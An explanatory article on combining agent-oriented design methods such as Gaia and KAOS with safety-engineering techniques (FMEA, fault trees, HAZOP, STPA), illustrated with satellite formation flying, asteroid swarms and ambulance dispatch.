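# Hazard analysis in the design of autonomous agents and multi-agent systems

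## Background: designing agents and analysing hazards

Hazard analysis in the design of autonomous agents is the search for ways that software that chooses its own actions could contribute to harm. It draws on two disciplines that developed separately. Agent-oriented software engineering provides methods for designing a system as a set of agents with roles, goals and interactions. Safety engineering provides methods for identifying how a system could cause injury, damage or other unacceptable outcomes, and for turning the findings into requirements. Approaches that combine them differ mainly in what the analyst examines, which may be the roles in the system, the agents' goals, the rules that bind the whole group, the control relations between parts, or single decisions in the setting where an agent makes them.

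### Agents and multi-agent systems

An agent is software, or a machine run by software, that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals in an environment. Wooldridge and Ciancarini, in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*, name four properties of agents. An agent is autonomous in that it decides what to do without direct human intervention, based on an internal state that other agents cannot access. It is reactive in that it perceives its environment, perhaps through imperfect sensors, and responds to changes in time. It is pro-active in that it takes the initiative towards a goal. It also has social ability, so it negotiates and cooperates with other agents, which may have their own goals. Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as an agent, but these four properties cover the ordinary cases.

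Combining these properties is harder than achieving any one of them. An ordinary procedure already has a goal in a limited sense, since the programmer states what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. That is enough for a compiler, because nothing relevant changes while it runs. When other agents are changing the same environment, the starting conditions can become false before the procedure finishes, or the goal can stop being worth achieving. The agent has to notice this in time to respond, but it cannot react to every change or it will never finish anything.

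Wooldridge and Ciancarini stress that agents differ from objects in who decides whether an action is carried out. Both have an internal state and exchange messages, so programmers who know object-oriented software often see little new in agents. But once an object has a public method, any other object can invoke it at any time and it runs, whereas an agent may decline a request. This matters for safety analysis because an analyst cannot tell from the code that sends a request whether the action will take place.

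In a multi-agent system, behaviour results from several agents interacting with one another and with their environment. Designers use these systems when no single computer controls the whole system, or when the system is open, so nobody can know at design time exactly which components will take part.

### What an agent-oriented methodology produces

An agent-oriented methodology is a design method whose basic units are agents, roles, goals and interactions. Of the several that exist, Gaia matters most for what follows. Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny set out its first version in *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*, then presented it under the name Gaia in *The Gaia Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design* (2000).

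Gaia treats a software system as an organisation. A role is a part in that organisation that an agent can take on, with its own duties, permissions and interactions. It resembles an office such as company president, which many people hold in turn. In a small firm, one person may hold several offices at once. The designer therefore decides which roles the system needs before deciding which agents will fill them. The design work starts from a statement of requirements and produces five models.

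| Stage | Model | What the designer writes down |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Roles model | Each role, with its interactions, permissions and responsibilities |
| Analysis | Interaction model | Each type of exchange between roles: its purpose, who starts it, who responds, the inputs, outputs and processing |
| Design | Agent model | The types of agent, the roles that each type combines, and how many of each will run |
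| Design | Services model | Each block of activity, with its inputs, outputs, pre-conditions and post-conditions |
| Design | Acquaintance model | Which types of agent can send messages to which |

Gaia does not specify how an agent carries out its services internally, which is a matter for ordinary software design. Wooldridge and colleagues also limited the method to systems of fewer than about 100 agents that serve one overall aim, and excluded true conflict between agents. *Multi-Agent Systems as Computational Organizations* (Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2005) describes a later version with a model of the environment and rules for the organisation as a whole.

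The method centres on the role schema, a one-page description of a role. The method's running example is a role that keeps an office coffee pot full. The schema lists the role's protocols, which are its standard patterns of interaction with other roles, such as the exchange with the coffee machine when the pot needs filling. It also lists activities, which are the computations that an agent in the role carries out alone (the first version had no separate entry for these), and permissions, which are the information that the role may read, change or generate. For example, the coffee filler may read whether the machine is full and change the recorded stock.

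Last come the responsibilities, and Gaia divides them in two. Liveness responsibilities state what the agent must bring about. For the coffee filler the designer writes them as a cycle:

CoffeeFiller = (Fill · InformWorkers · CheckStock · AwaitEmpty)^ω

The dots mean "followed by" and the ω means the cycle repeats forever. Safety responsibilities are invariants, conditions that must hold in every state of the system for as long as the role lasts. The only one here is coffeeStock > 0.

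The method's case study is a British Telecom process for quoting customers a price for a network installation. One role, the quote manager, gathers a credit check, a legal opinion and a design before a quote goes out. The role's safety responsibilities are to give no quote to a customer with a bad credit rating and no quote for an illegal service. The designer later derives the pre-conditions and post-conditions of each service from conditions like these, so a condition can reach the finished software only if someone thought to include it in the role schema.

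### From a loss to a safety requirement

Safety engineers begin with the outcomes they want to prevent. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as something stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury, property damage, mission failure or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions.

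The two definitions are separate because designers control only part of what happens. Whether a release of radioactive material from a power plant kills anyone depends on the wind and on how near the closest town is. The plant's engineers can influence the release but not the wind, so the release is the hazard. A hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to be in. "Aircraft in flight" can end in a loss, but it isn't a hazard, because an aircraft has to fly to be useful. *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a hazard more loosely, as any source of potential harm, which makes a tank of fuel a hazard just by being there. The narrower definition suits software design better, since a designer can write a condition on a state and check it.

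From a hazard, engineers derive a safety goal, a top-level statement of the hazard that they must prevent or limit. From the safety goal they derive safety requirements, which are checkable conditions on the system or one of its parts. Leveson and Thomas give an example from aviation that covers most of the distance:

- Loss: people die or suffer injury.
- Hazard: aircraft in flight come closer together than the minimum separation.
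- Safety goal: aircraft must keep the minimum separation from other aircraft and objects.
- Further safety goal, in case the first one fails: if aircraft do come too close, the system must detect it and take measures to prevent a collision.

Leveson and Thomas call these last two statements system-level constraints, and they obtain the first by inverting the hazard. They advise against naming a device, such as a collision-avoidance system, this early because doing so hides better options. Designers turn constraints into requirements once they have divided up the work. Suppose they plan a tracking agent, which reports where each aircraft is, and a separation agent, which tells pilots to change course. One testable safety requirement might then be that the tracking agent reports every aircraft's position at least once every five seconds (the figure is only for illustration).

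A hazard can exist without any failure, though beginners often confuse the two. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when car ferries on the coast of Washington state came to a standstill. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the device, and the disabled cars blocked the decks until tow trucks arrived. Every part had worked as its designers intended. Such problems are likely to be common in a system of many agents, each with its own designer.

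Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson (2015) point out in *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* that software contributes to hazards only within a larger system, by controlling something wrongly or by misleading operators. An analyst therefore cannot judge the safety of an agent's program without knowing what the agent is connected to.

### Forward search, backward search and guide words

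Hazard analysis is a systematic search for hazards and their causes that engineers use to derive safety requirements. The three classic forms are all more than fifty years old and date from before computers were common in engineered systems.

Failure modes and effects analysis works forward from causes to effects. The analyst takes one component or function at a time, lists the ways it can go wrong (its failure modes) and records the effects of each in a table, first locally and then on the whole system. A version that also ranks the effects by severity is called failure modes, effects and criticality analysis. In the aviation example, one function is the tracking agent's position report, and one failure mode is that the report arrives late. The local effect is that the separation agent works from an old position. The system may then judge two aircraft to be far apart while they are converging.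 This suggests requiring the separation agent to reject positions older than some limit. Because the analyst considers failures one at a time, the method can easily miss combinations of them. According to Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA turned away from quantitative risk analysis because an early calculation gave a very low probability of taking astronauts to the moon and back. It relied on failure modes and effects analysis and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

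Fault tree analysis searches backward. The analyst starts from one undesired event, the top event, and asks what could bring it about, then asks the same of each cause, down to basic events that need no further explanation. Logic gates join the levels: an AND gate where all the causes are necessary, an OR gate where any one suffices. Let the top event T be that two aircraft lose separation and nobody corrects it. This happens if their paths converge (A) and either the separation agent sends no instruction (B) or a pilot does not follow the instruction (C), so that

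T = A AND (B OR C).

The tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce T, are {A, B} and {A, C}. They are the main result of the analysis. If the events are rare and independent, the probability of T is roughly P(A)·P(B) + P(A)·P(C). If a cut set has only one member, a single fault is enough to cause the top event. A cut set made up of identical components is also suspect, because one manufacturing defect can disable them all. Similarly, one bug can disable every backup agent that runs a copy of the same program. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that a fault tree covers only its own top event and only the faults that the analyst considers realistic.

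A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from the intended behaviour of the design. A team of specialists under a trained leader divides the system into parts and states the design intent of each, meaning the range of behaviour that its designers want. The team then applies a fixed set of guide words to each property of the part, to prompt ideas about how it could deviate from that intent. iTeh Standards, a distributor of technical standards, gives "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" as examples, and there are others for time and sequence. For the tracking agent's reports, "no" suggests a missing position, "more" suggests two positions for one aircraft, and "less" might suggest a position without an altitude. The team looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation and records them. Finding a remedy is secondary. Because the method relies on the team's imagination, the result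 depends heavily on who is on the team.

HAZOP is broader than the other two methods because it covers deviations that are not component failures. These are still deviations from a design intent, however, and the intent itself may be dangerous, as the rental company's was when its cars were on a ferry. Leveson and Thomas make this objection to the older methods generally, as part of their argument for STPA, a newer method that looks for unsafe control actions and their causes.

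### Two meanings of "safety" and two of "goal"

The word "safety" in a Gaia role schema comes from formal specification, the part of computer science that expresses the properties of programs in logic. There, a safety property is a condition that something bad never happens, and the designer decides what counts as bad. In safety engineering, the word concerns harm. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, define safety as the absence of losses.

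A safety property sometimes does protect people from injury. Wooldridge and colleagues give the example that a reactor's temperature always stays between 0 and 100, and a breach of that could well hurt someone. Their worked examples are also safety properties, but they don't protect anyone from injury. They rule out an empty coffee pot, which is an inconvenience, and a quote to a customer with bad credit, which is a commercial risk.

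Gaia can also class a requirement that protects people as liveness rather than safety. An agent that does nothing satisfies every responsibility in the safety line of the quote manager's schema, because it never issues a wrong quote, but a separation agent that does nothing is what the engineers fear. The further safety goal in the aviation example, that the system must detect a loss of separation and act on it, has the form "a request is always followed by a response", which Gaia classes as liveness. (Adding a deadline makes it a safety property in the formal sense too, because a missed deadline is a definite bad event.) An analyst who wants to know how a Gaia design protects people therefore has to read both kinds of responsibility, and cannot assume that the ones called "safety" are about preventing harm.

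"Goal" also has two meanings. An agent's goal is a state of affairs that the agent tries to bring about, such as delivering a passenger to an address. A safety goal in ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, is a statement that engineers write during development. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (Balu, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence. The engineers first define the item under study, with its functions, interfaces and boundaries. They then look for hazardous events, often with a HAZOP, and rate each by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. The three ratings determine its integrity level. The engineers write a safety goal for each hazardous event and merge similar goals, giving the merged goal the highest integrity level among them. They then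 derive requirements for the whole system, followed by requirements for its components, using techniques such as fault trees.

This procedure does not require the vehicle's software to represent the safety goal. The car may satisfy the goal through a mechanical limit, or through a program that represents no goals at all. An agent can also violate a safety goal while pursuing its own goal faultlessly.

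### The missing procedure

Dehlinger and Lutz, in *Bi-Directional Safety Analysis for Product-Line, Multi-Agent Systems*, state the gap between the disciplines most directly. Every role schema in Gaia has a line for safety properties, but Gaia has no structured way to discover which properties belong there and no process for checking whether the listed ones cover the possible hazards. Their example is a group of satellites that fly in formation. One role assigns new positions, and its safety entry is to prevent collisions while the satellites rearrange themselves. This entry identifies the right danger but doesn't help a programmer see how a collision might happen, for instance when one satellite's move stops halfway and the others continue as if it had finished. Only a separate failure analysis led Dehlinger and Lutz to add a requirement that a move either completes or does not happen at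 all.

Formal proof does not close the gap between design and hazard analysis, because a verification tool can show that a program satisfies every property on a list, but the proof is only as good as the list. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues describe the same division in software engineering generally, where safety engineers carry out the hazard analysis separately and developers are usually unfamiliar with it. The standards allow this division, since ISO 26262 and its military counterpart MIL-STD-882 prescribe a general process but no particular technique.

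Designers have a practical reason to analyse hazards early. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that the serious problems in software-heavy systems now tend to lie in the requirements, and that changing requirements late is extremely expensive and can make a project fail. When a major finding would force a redesign, reviewers are under strong pressure not to make one, and the safety review becomes an attempt to show that the system is safe. Leveson's example is the British Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The accident report concluded that the reviewers had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe when they should have been looking for unsafe features.

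Leveson, the leading developer of the rival method, puts part of the blame on the older techniques, saying that they need a fairly detailed model of the system before anyone can use them. This claim is a little too strong, since Stamatelatos and colleagues apply fault trees to systems still in design, using generic data in place of measurements. But the IEC guide supports the general point for HAZOP, which needs more detail about the system than a checklist does.

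A Gaia role schema is useful for hazard analysis because it has more structure than a concept but exists before anyone has written code. It lists what each role does and what information it may access, and these responsibilities and interfaces are still text. The designer also combines roles into agents. In the British Telecom study, for example, the role that deals with the customer and the role that manages the quote became a single agent. The considerations that Wooldridge and colleagues give for such choices are convenience, efficiency and how easily people can understand the result, but not independence. If one role is there to check another, putting both in one agent means that a single crash stops both the work and the check. An analyst who sees this in the roles model can add a few lines requiring the two roles to stay in separate agents. Once the system is running, the same change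 requires a new agent, new messages and another round of testing.

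## Analysing how each role can fail

An analyst can fill in the safety line of a Gaia role schema by running a failure analysis on the rest of the schema. Dehlinger and Lutz developed this approach in a series of papers between 2005 and 2011. It makes sense because a failure analysis needs a list of functions and a list of data, and the schema already contains both, as activities and permissions. The analyst therefore does not have to build and maintain a second model of the system.

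The analysis also has a definite end. The method applies four guide words to each activity and four to each data item, so a role with *a* activities and *d* data items produces 4(*a* + *d*) questions. A reviewer can see which ones nobody has answered. The answers go back into the schema, which the programmers have to read anyway. In a fleet of nearly identical agents, one analysis can cover many of them.

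### A role that moves satellites

Dehlinger and Lutz based the formation-flying satellites described earlier loosely on the requirements for TechSat21, a proposed mission for a cluster of cooperating satellites, each weighing less than 100 kilograms. TechSat21 was due to launch in January 2006, but the project ended in late 2003. A later mission reused much of its software.

The role that assigns new positions, the Cluster Allocation Planner, does so to make the satellites use up their fuel evenly. It may have to do this when a satellite joins the cluster or fails. In outline, its schema contains:

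- **Activities and protocols:** nine in all, among them CalculateDeltaV (delta-V is the change in velocity that a manoeuvre needs), UpdateClusterInformation, SendMoveNewPosMsg and MoveNewPos, in which a satellite moves to its new position.
- **Permissions:** the role may read a satellite's position, velocity increment and identification number, change the position and velocity increment, and generate a list of new positions.
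- **Liveness:** optimise fuel use across the cluster.
- **Safety:** prevent collisions while the cluster rearranges itself.

### Searching forward from each activity

The forward search is a failure modes, effects and criticality analysis adapted to software. The analyst applies four guide words to one activity: halt or abnormal termination, omission, incorrect logic, and timing or order. The local effect covers only the role or agent being analysed, so hazards from interactions between agents should appear in the system effect. After rating how critical each failure is, the analyst adds any failure modes that the guide words did not suggest.

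For MoveNewPos, Dehlinger and Lutz publish three rows:

| Guide word | Local effect | System effect | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt or abnormal termination | The satellite stops before reaching its new position, and its position data may be wrong for a time | The satellite is not where the others expect it, so they may collide | Major |
| Omission | The satellite does not move, and its position data may be wrong for a time | The satellite is still in its old position when the others may expect it to have left, so they may collide | Major |
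| Timing or order | The satellite moves at some later, unknown time, and its position data may be wrong until then | The satellite is not in its new position at the expected time, so they may collide | Critical |

In all three rows the wrong data can also spoil other activities, such as the calculation of the next manoeuvre.

All three failures could cause a collision, yet the late move is rated more critical than the halted move or the omitted move. The paper doesn't explain why, but perhaps a late move is worse because no other satellite can tell when it will begin. The rating matters because the designers later choose a level of criticality below which they don't require a remedy. If they had set that level at "critical", the halted and omitted moves would both have dropped out of the analysis, although either could cause the same accident.

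Incorrect logic has no row in the published excerpt. For this activity it could mean that a satellite flies to the wrong place.

The analyst then applies guide words to the data in the same way, using "incorrect value", "absent value", "wrong timing" and "duplicated value". This can reveal hazards that analysing the activities does not. For example, if the list of new positions contains a duplicated value, two satellites could be sent to the same position and collide, even if both carry out MoveNewPos perfectly.

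### Searching backward and comparing the results

The backward search uses fault trees. The top events usually come from existing hazard lists or engineers' knowledge of the domain, and a team can build the trees at the same time as the failure table. If the table exists first, each hazard in it can also become a top event. For TechSat21, the obvious top event is a collision between satellites.

Dehlinger and Lutz then check the table and the trees against each other. Every sufficiently critical hazard in the table should be the top event of a tree, and every failure in the table that can lead to that hazard should be among the tree's lowest-level causes. Conversely, a cause in the tree with no matching row points to a gap in the table.

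The table's major and critical failures all led to a collision, which the fault trees already covered, so the top events matched. The causes differed, because the tree for "satellite collision" omitted the possibility of MoveNewPos happening at the wrong time, the only failure in the published table with the highest rating.

Dehlinger and Lutz attribute the omission to a known weakness of fault trees. An ordinary AND gate can represent two events both happening, but not an event happening too late or events happening in the wrong order. *Dynamic Event/Fault Tree Analysis of Multi-agent Systems Using Galileo* (Dehlinger and Dugan, 2008) later used dynamic fault trees, which have gates for sequences of events.

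Timing failures deserve this attention. In *Using Defect Reports to Build Requirements Knowledge in Product Lines*, Lutz and Rouquette (2009) studied defects from the integration and testing of two spacecraft with related flight software. They note that requirements defects often come from subtle interactions between subsystems, and that many of these interactions involve timing. The other common source they name is new knowledge about the environment, which is harder to get from a role schema.

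The comparison shows that the two searches are consistent, but not that they are complete, because a cause that both miss produces no mismatch. Dehlinger and Lutz's claim that it verifies completeness is therefore too strong.

### Writing the requirements back into the role

The analyst now checks that the software deals with the local effect of every failure mode at or above the chosen level of criticality. For a data item, the remedy might be a check that the value is reasonable given other data. For an activity, it might be a guard that lets the activity run only under the right conditions and at the right time. The analyst also checks that the remedy prevents the hazard in the fault tree. If it doesn't, the software may fail to meet its safety requirements.

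For MoveNewPos, Dehlinger and Lutz arrive at these additions to the role:

- The move must be atomic, which is the all-or-nothing condition mentioned earlier.
- Alternatively, a new protocol called NotifyFinishMoveNewPos has the satellite tell the others, or a master satellite, whether it has completed the move.
- Each move must finish by a stated deadline.

These requirements still need work. A database can make an operation atomic by undoing a half-finished change, but a satellite cannot undo a thruster burn, and going back uses more fuel. Even if the designers could make the move atomic, a failed move would leave the satellite in its old position. This is the failure in the omission row of the same table, and it could cause the same collision. The notice of completion should therefore supplement atomic moves rather than replace them. The satellites also need the deadline, because one that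 has lost power will not send a notice, and the others need a set time after which to treat silence as a failed move.

An analyst who applied the guide word "omission" to the new protocol would find that last problem immediately. But as Dehlinger and Lutz describe the procedure, it covers activities and data items but not protocols, so messages between agents get no rows of their own. This gap is strange in a method for multi-agent systems, but it is easy to close because the guide words come from an earlier list meant for failures in both data communication and event processing.

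Dehlinger and Lutz say that engineers could overlook requirements like these without the method. This is plausible, but the example does not test it. The method's inventors applied it to a mission that never flew, and nobody asked engineers to analyse the same role with a different method.

### Reusing the analysis across similar agents

Doing this for every agent in a large fleet would be slow. The proposed solution is to treat the fleet as a product line, a set of systems that share a core of features and differ only in ways that the designers have listed in advance. For satellites, Dehlinger and Lutz, in *A Product-Line Approach to Promote Asset Reuse in Multi-Agent Systems*, take the main variation to be the level of intelligence at which an agent performs a role:

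- **I4:** it receives and executes commands.
- **I3:** it also makes local plans.
- **I2:** it also interacts with other agents and knows part of the state of the cluster.
- **I1:** it makes plans for the whole cluster and knows its full state.

An agent can change level while running. One satellite might plan for the cluster at I1 while several others work at I3, ready to take over if the planner fails. The schema in the TechSat21 example describes the planner at I1. The designers record what each level adds to the role, and analysts can reuse the same failure table for every satellite that has the activities listed in it.

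In *Gaia-PL* (2011), Dehlinger and Lutz used this idea to extend the whole design method. They tried the extended method on the Prospecting Asteroid Mission, a NASA concept for exploring the asteroid belt with a swarm of up to 1,000 spacecraft, each weighing less than a kilogram. About 80% would be workers with one scientific instrument each, and the rest would be leaders and messengers. NASA expected to lose 60–70% of the spacecraft during the mission, so some had to be able to change roles.

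The role that warns of solar storms has passive, warm-spare and active versions. In ordinary Gaia, the designer writes a separate schema for each and repeats the passive version's contents in the other two, whereas in Gaia-PL the other two inherit those contents.

The study began with 97 high-level requirements, of which 35 (36%) applied to every spacecraft. From these, Dehlinger and Lutz defined 13 roles in 52 schemas, enough to specify 160 spacecraft configurations. Ordinary Gaia needed 48 schemas, but they contained far more repetition. In 33 of them, 147 of the 222 requirements duplicated requirements already written elsewhere.

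The headline result is that Gaia-PL cut design and documentation time by 48%. It comes from a calculation. Writing the 39 schemas for the variations took about 30 minutes each, or 19.5 hours in total, which works out at 7.3 minutes per requirement. Dehlinger and Lutz assumed that each of the 147 duplicates would take equally long, which adds 17.8 hours for ordinary Gaia:

17.8 / (19.5 + 17.8) ≈ 48%

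This probably overstates the saving, since copying a requirement takes much less time than writing a new one. A single analyst also did all the work, using requirements reconstructed from published descriptions because the originals were unavailable. The count of duplicates is better evidence, and duplication also matters for safety because someone has to find and correct every copy when a safety requirement changes. The study measured effort and repetition, but not whether Gaia-PL helps anyone find hazards.

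### Reusing fault trees

*PLFaultCAT* (Dehlinger and Lutz, 2006) addresses that question more directly, with a tool for reusing the safety analysis itself. Engineers build one fault tree for the whole product line and label each lowest-level cause with the features it depends on. For a new product, they select its features from a list, and the tool marks for removal the branches that depend only on features the product lacks.

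The test case was a family of floating weather stations. The tree for "inaccurate wind speed reported" had 92 nodes: 55 failures and 37 labels for features. One of the failures was a report in the wrong units, which can happen only in stations that can report in units other than knots.

Dehlinger and Lutz derived trees for two stations. For the first, which had several wind sensors and reported in kilometres per hour, the tool removed about 16% of the failure nodes automatically, and tidying up by hand brought the reduction to just over 25%. For the second, which had an emergency switch, the figures were 13% and 17%. Engineers can therefore reuse most of the tree for each product, but the study did not measure how many hours this saves.

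Dehlinger and Lutz found that the event above an AND gate can still occur in a product that lacks one of the causes under it, even though the gate is supposed to require them all, so they want an engineer to examine each such case during the tidying. Engineers can also derive new requirements from AND gates. When two optional features cause trouble only in combination, the designers can forbid any product that has both. Dehlinger, Humphrey and colleagues (2007) connected the tool to a requirements management tool so that engineers can explore the hazards of a proposed combination of features before they develop it.

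Reuse can also make the fault tree a weaker check on the failure table. To save effort, the engineers in the weather-station study drafted the tree from the table, following each effect back to its listed causes. A tree made this way will agree with the table almost automatically. If the TechSat21 tree had come from the table, it would have contained the timing failure from the start, but comparing the two could not have exposed any failure missing from the table.

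Agents also fit the product-line idea less well than weather stations do. If a weather station has no emergency switch, analysts can permanently remove the branch of the tree that covers it. A satellite that can rise from I3 to I1 needs the branches for both levels, so the most flexible agents benefit least from pruning. Changing level can also cause failures. If two satellites both become planners at I1, they may send out conflicting positions, but the planner's schema has no activity for changing level, so analysts have nothing to apply the guide words to.

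Feng and Lutz point out a more general limit on reuse in *Bi-Directional Safety Analysis of Product Lines*. Safety is a property of a single system, so engineers must re-evaluate and complete the shared analysis for each product. Their case was the door controls of an automated house, with a front door, a bedroom door and a security door. The doors have to keep intruders out but also respond properly to a fire, and how they respond depends partly on whether they recognise people by fingerprint or by voice. The two-way search found missing and incorrect safety requirements, some of which affected all three doors. Engineers who find a shared error can correct it for the whole product line at once, but one they miss will be in every product, which in the asteroid mission would mean up to 160 kinds of spacecraft.

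### What the guide words leave to the analyst

The guide words help an analyst think of failures, but not work out their effects on the system. The system effect column has to hold almost everything that distinguishes a multi-agent system from a single program. Dehlinger and Lutz acknowledge that both searches are limited by the analyst's knowledge of the system and its domain.

Tracing the effects of a failure takes a lot of knowledge, even in the simple case of a late satellite. The other satellites can keep out of its way if they track its actual position, but they may fly into it if they rely on the plan. The planner's schema does not show which will happen, so the analyst has to look at how the other roles use position data. Gaia's acquaintance model helps a little by showing which types of agent can send messages to which, but it does not show what the recipients will do. In a large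 swarm, the effect may also pass through several agents before it does any harm, and a table with one column for local effects and one for system effects has no place for the steps in between.

A more basic objection is that an agent can cause harm by making a poor decision when no part of it has failed. Suppose the planner finds an arrangement that evens out fuel use very well but requires two satellites to cross paths. The planner sends a correct list, and both satellites start on time and move as instructed, but they may collide on the way. Before a collision, none of the guide words describes anything that has gone wrong, except perhaps "incorrect logic", and the planner's logic may be exactly what its designers specified.

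Defenders of the method can reasonably reply that the procedure explicitly allows extra failure modes, so an analyst can add "unsuitable choice" to the list. The backward search also starts from the collision rather than from a component. Someone who asks how two satellites could end up in the same place may well think of crossing paths, and would then notice that the failure table has no row for this. The resulting requirement is that, before sending out new positions, the planner must check the distance between satellites along their whole routes and not just at the end.

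The reply works well for this example because collision is a familiar hazard and distance is easy to check. It is less convincing for a new kind of system, which may have no list of known hazards. A guide word such as "unsuitable choice" prompts the analyst to consider bad decisions but doesn't indicate which decisions would be bad. For the planner, the best clue to those is the liveness line of its schema, which requires it to optimise fuel use. A planner that gives this aim too much weight will choose routes that use less fuel even when they cross. But the analyst applies the guide words only to activities and data, so the procedure never prompts anyone to ask what could happen if the planner pursued that aim too well.

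## Deriving safety goals from the agents' goals

A satellite planner that evens out fuel use by sending two satellites across each other's path serves one of the system's goals but undermines another. An analyst can see this conflict from a list of the system's goals, but not from the planner's activities and data. In goal-oriented requirements engineering, the analyst starts by listing what the whole system should achieve, then breaks this into goals that single agents can achieve and asks what could prevent each one.

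### Why start from goals

An analyst can examine goals before the rest of the design exists. By the time someone writes a Gaia role schema, the designers have largely decided which tasks belong to software and which to people, and an analyst can do little more than add checks to the roles. While the design is only a set of goals, the designers can still respond to a hazard by moving a task from software to a person or removing the need for it. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), give this freedom as their main reason for working with goals. They point out that techniques for handling exceptions later in development assume that the requirements are correct and complete, which is rarely true.

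Goals also show why a requirement exists. An engineer who wants to save fuel might relax the deadline for each satellite to finish its move, mistaking it for a performance target. If the model links the deadline to the goal of preventing collisions, the engineer can see what the change would put at risk. Goals tend to change less often than the requirements that serve them, so this link is likely to survive a redesign.

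A list of goals also lets an analyst look for conflicts that can arise even when nothing has failed. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call a set of goals divergent if some condition makes them logically inconsistent. For the planner, the condition is any arrangement in which the most even use of fuel requires crossing paths. The analyst can then write a safety goal requiring the planner to reject such arrangements, however much they even out fuel use.

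### Finding obstacles in KAOS

Van Lamsweerde and Letier use KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied"), a goal-oriented method that treats people, devices and software as agents. The analyst draws a goal model, a diagram that breaks each goal into subgoals until a single agent can take responsibility for each one. A goal at the bottom of the diagram is a requirement if the new software is responsible for it. If a person or device in the environment is responsible for it, the goal is an assumption, which the designers generally cannot enforce.

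First drafts of goals are usually too ideal. "An ambulance reaches every incident promptly" ignores traffic, breakdowns and wrong addresses. KAOS calls such conditions obstacles. An obstacle O to a goal G must satisfy two tests, given what the analyst knows about the domain:

- O and the domain knowledge together imply that G fails.
- O does not contradict the domain knowledge, so it could really happen.

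An aircraft's reverse thrust, which helps it to brake after landing, provides a short example. The goal is that reverse thrust is available whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. The designers split it in two:

MovingOnRunway ⇒ WheelsTurning (an assumption about the aircraft and the runway)

WheelsTurning ⇒ ReverseThrustEnabled (a requirement on the software)

In the temporal logic that KAOS uses, A ⇒ B means that whenever A is true, so is B. The symbol ◊ means "at some time", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The analyst then looks for obstacles to the assumption in three steps.

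1. Negate it: ◊(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsTurning).
2. Find something that must be true for the wheels to turn. One such fact is WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬Aquaplaning, because tyres that ride on a film of water lose their grip.
3. Put the opposite of that fact in place of ¬WheelsTurning: ◊(MovingOnRunway ∧ Aquaplaning).

The result is an obstacle that can occur on any wet runway. Repeating the last two steps with other facts gives two more obstacles, that the wheels are not out and that they are blocked. In all three cases the software meets its requirement, but the pilots still have no reverse thrust. The example comes from a real incident.

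If an obstacle is still too vague to act on, the analyst repeats the procedure on it, which produces a fault tree whose top event is the failure of a goal. Dehlinger and Lutz had to take their top events mostly from existing hazard lists, whereas a KAOS analyst can generate them from the goal model.

For analysts who don't want to use formal logic, van Lamsweerde and Letier offer prompts that work like guide words but depend on the kind of goal. If an agent has to monitor something, the analyst asks whether the information could be unavailable, late or wrong. If it could be wrong, the analyst asks further questions, such as whether it could be out of date or in units the agent doesn't expect. These prompts are quicker than the formal procedure but don't guarantee a correct or complete result. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend starting from the goals at the bottom of the diagram, where obstacles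 are most specific, and searching exhaustively for obstacles to safety goals.

### Resolving an obstacle

Once the analyst has found an obstacle, the designers choose what to do about it. Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate the choices with the London Ambulance Service, whose computerised dispatch system failed twice in October and November 1992. The software chose an ambulance and sent a printed order to its station, but sometimes a different crew took the order. The system then had a wrong record of which ambulances were free. Many of the reported failures came from handling this obstacle badly. The designers could have dealt with it in several ways:

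| Strategy | What changes |
|---|---|
| Substitute the goal and reassign the decision | The order no longer names an ambulance, and the crews at the station decide which one goes |
| Prevent the obstacle | A new goal says that no ambulance leaves without its own order, and a person or an automatic barrier enforces it |
| Change the environment | The printed order omits the address, which appears only on a terminal inside the chosen ambulance |
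| Limit the consequences | The crew tells the radio operator about the swap, and the operator corrects the record |
| Make the obstacle rarer | Managers reward crews that follow the order or penalise those that don't |

Some of these remedies create new hazards. If the address appears only on the terminal and the terminal breaks, the crew will not know where to go. Each remedy adds or changes goals, so the analyst has to search for obstacles again.

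Designers can also weaken the goal. Ambulances break down, so a system can't guarantee that every dispatched ambulance reaches its incident. The weaker goal is that an ambulance arrives if it doesn't break down on the way. On its own, this change would hide the hazard, because the patient would still be left waiting after a breakdown. In KAOS, the analyst must therefore carry the new condition through the rest of the model. A related goal then becomes stricter, requiring that every reported incident get an ambulance that doesn't break down, which in practice means sending a replacement.

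Van Lamsweerde and Letier tested the method by rebuilding the dispatch system's goal model from the official inquiry report and deriving obstacles from the model. The obstacles covered the problems that occurred in the two failures and many others that could have occurred. This is weak evidence that the method would have predicted the failures, because the analysts took some of the goals from the same report that described what went wrong, so they already knew about the problems when they built the model. They also tried the method on a standard meeting-scheduling exercise, for which Colin Potts had earlier found 17 obstacles informally. The formal technique generated all 17 and about a dozen more, which suggests that it adds something to careful thought, though the inventors were again applying their own method.

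### Actors and dependencies in i* and Tropos

KAOS breaks goals down from the top, while the i* language, which Eric Yu introduced in 1995, focuses on who relies on whom. Its basic unit is the actor, which may be a person, organisation, machine or program. An actor can have goals, tasks, resources it needs, and qualities it wants, such as speed. In a dependency, one actor relies on another for one of these things.

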